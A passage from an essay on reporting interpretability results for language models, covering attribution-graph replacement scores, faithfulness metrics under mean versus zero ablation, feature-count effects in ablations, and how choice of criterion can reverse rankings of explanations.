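| Country swap | Expected currency in 17 of 30 English prompts; none with random features |
| Settings | One strength and one layer range, chosen on ten separate prompts |
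| Omissions | Causes of attention patterns, inactive features, relationships on other inputs |

The three replacement scores divide the influence missing from the diagram by cause. Reconstruction error accounts for 45% of the influence on the output, pruning removes 21%, and the researchers leave out another 22% when they select features for the diagram. The diagram accounts for the remaining 12%, which includes any direct paths from the prompt to the output.

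The accompanying text could read:

> "Peru" features contribute to the answer "sol" on this prompt. Suppressing them lowers the probability of "sol" more than suppressing any of 100 random groups of features does. On English prompts, replacing them with features for another country often changes the answer to that country's currency. The diagram accounts for 12% of the influence on the output, and 45% ends in reconstruction error. Much of that error occurs on "Lima" just before the "Peru" features become active, so the graph does not establish how the model identifies the country. The experiments did not include interventions in French.

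This wording treats the "Peru" features as one contributor to the answer. The swap experiment doesn't show that the path in the diagram is the whole mechanism, since 13 of the 30 swaps failed and the model could also use other routes when a swap succeeds. A sentence such as "the model finds the country and then looks up its currency" would overstate the result by suggesting that no other route contributes.

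The French results could mean that the model works differently in French or that the dictionary represents French text less well. Under either explanation, it is accurate to say that the graphs explain less of the computation in French.

### Objections to reporting scores

Ameisen and colleagues don't treat the graph scores as "fundamental quantities to be optimized". Journals and companies have good reason not to require a minimum score, because researchers could meet it by activating more features, choosing easier prompts or favouring dictionaries that skip steps. Ameisen and colleagues do use the scores to find prompts on which the method performs poorly, and readers need them to tell whether a published graph comes from such a prompt. Reporting L0 and all attempted prompts alongside the scores lets readers see whether a high score might come from more active features or easier prompts.

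The decision not to score the diagrams is harder to argue against. The diagrams often leave out "boring" but necessary features, so a low score could make a useful diagram look wrong. But without a score, a reader can't tell whether a diagram omits a few routine features or most of the computation.

Hanna and Ameisen show how to report a small share of influence without dismissing it. They found that the share passing through their planning features was not large. They suggest that much of the rest comes from features that activate when an article is needed and promote both "a" and "an". If so, the planning features may be a small part of the graph and still help determine which article the model outputs.

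Researchers could make this kind of explanation more systematic by comparing related prompts. Ameisen and colleagues suggest ignoring features present on every prompt in a family, although they leave the details to future work. A paper could list those features as a separate group and give their share of the influence. This would distinguish routine features from error, but it would need care, since a feature can be common to a family and still be part of the mechanism under study.

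Faithfulness scores also depend on how researchers remove the rest of the model. Suppose the correct answer leads by 5 logits in the full model. With all activations outside a circuit set to their averages, the lead is 4, and with the circuit's activations averaged too, it is 1. The circuit's faithfulness is then (4 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.75. If setting activations to zero instead gives leads of 2 and −1, the same circuit's faithfulness is (2 + 1)/(5 + 1), or 0.5.

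The measured effect of an intervention also depends on how many features it changes. In the agent-memory study, zeroing the ten main writing features changed the target's probability by 0.697 more than zeroing random features in the 4-billion-parameter model, and by 0.224 more in the 8-billion-parameter model. With 100 features, the differences were 0.721 and 0.358. The smaller model's effect was therefore about three times as large as the larger model's with ten features, but only about twice as large with 100.

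Mao and colleagues reported both results and several in between. They concluded that the larger model probably spreads the computation over more features, which they couldn't have learned from the ten-feature test alone. If a result changes with the ablation method, researchers should report how it changes and claim only what holds across reasonable choices of method.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves, for three common measures, that the choice of criterion can reverse a ranking of explanations. The paper concerns explanations based on a model's inputs, but the same can happen with features. Suppose a model normally gives the right answer a probability of 0.9. Keeping only feature A gives 0.6, and keeping only feature B gives 0.5, so A ranks higher on a test of sufficiency. Removing A lowers the probability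 only to 0.8, because a third feature can partly replace it. Removing B lowers it to 0.65, so B ranks higher on a test of how much the answer depends on each feature.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that researchers have to justify the criterion by how people will use the explanation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, similarly propose evaluating interpretability claims along five dimensions instead of one. For an attribution graph, the test should depend on the claim. If the claim is that a feature contributes to an answer, the test is to remove it and compare the effect with that of removing random features. If the claim is that a set of features is enough to produce the answer, the test is to run the model with only those features. Zhao and colleagues claim that graph statistics can detect faulty reasoning, so the relevant test is accuracy on new reasoning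 steps, but high accuracy wouldn't show that the graphs describe the original model's mechanism.
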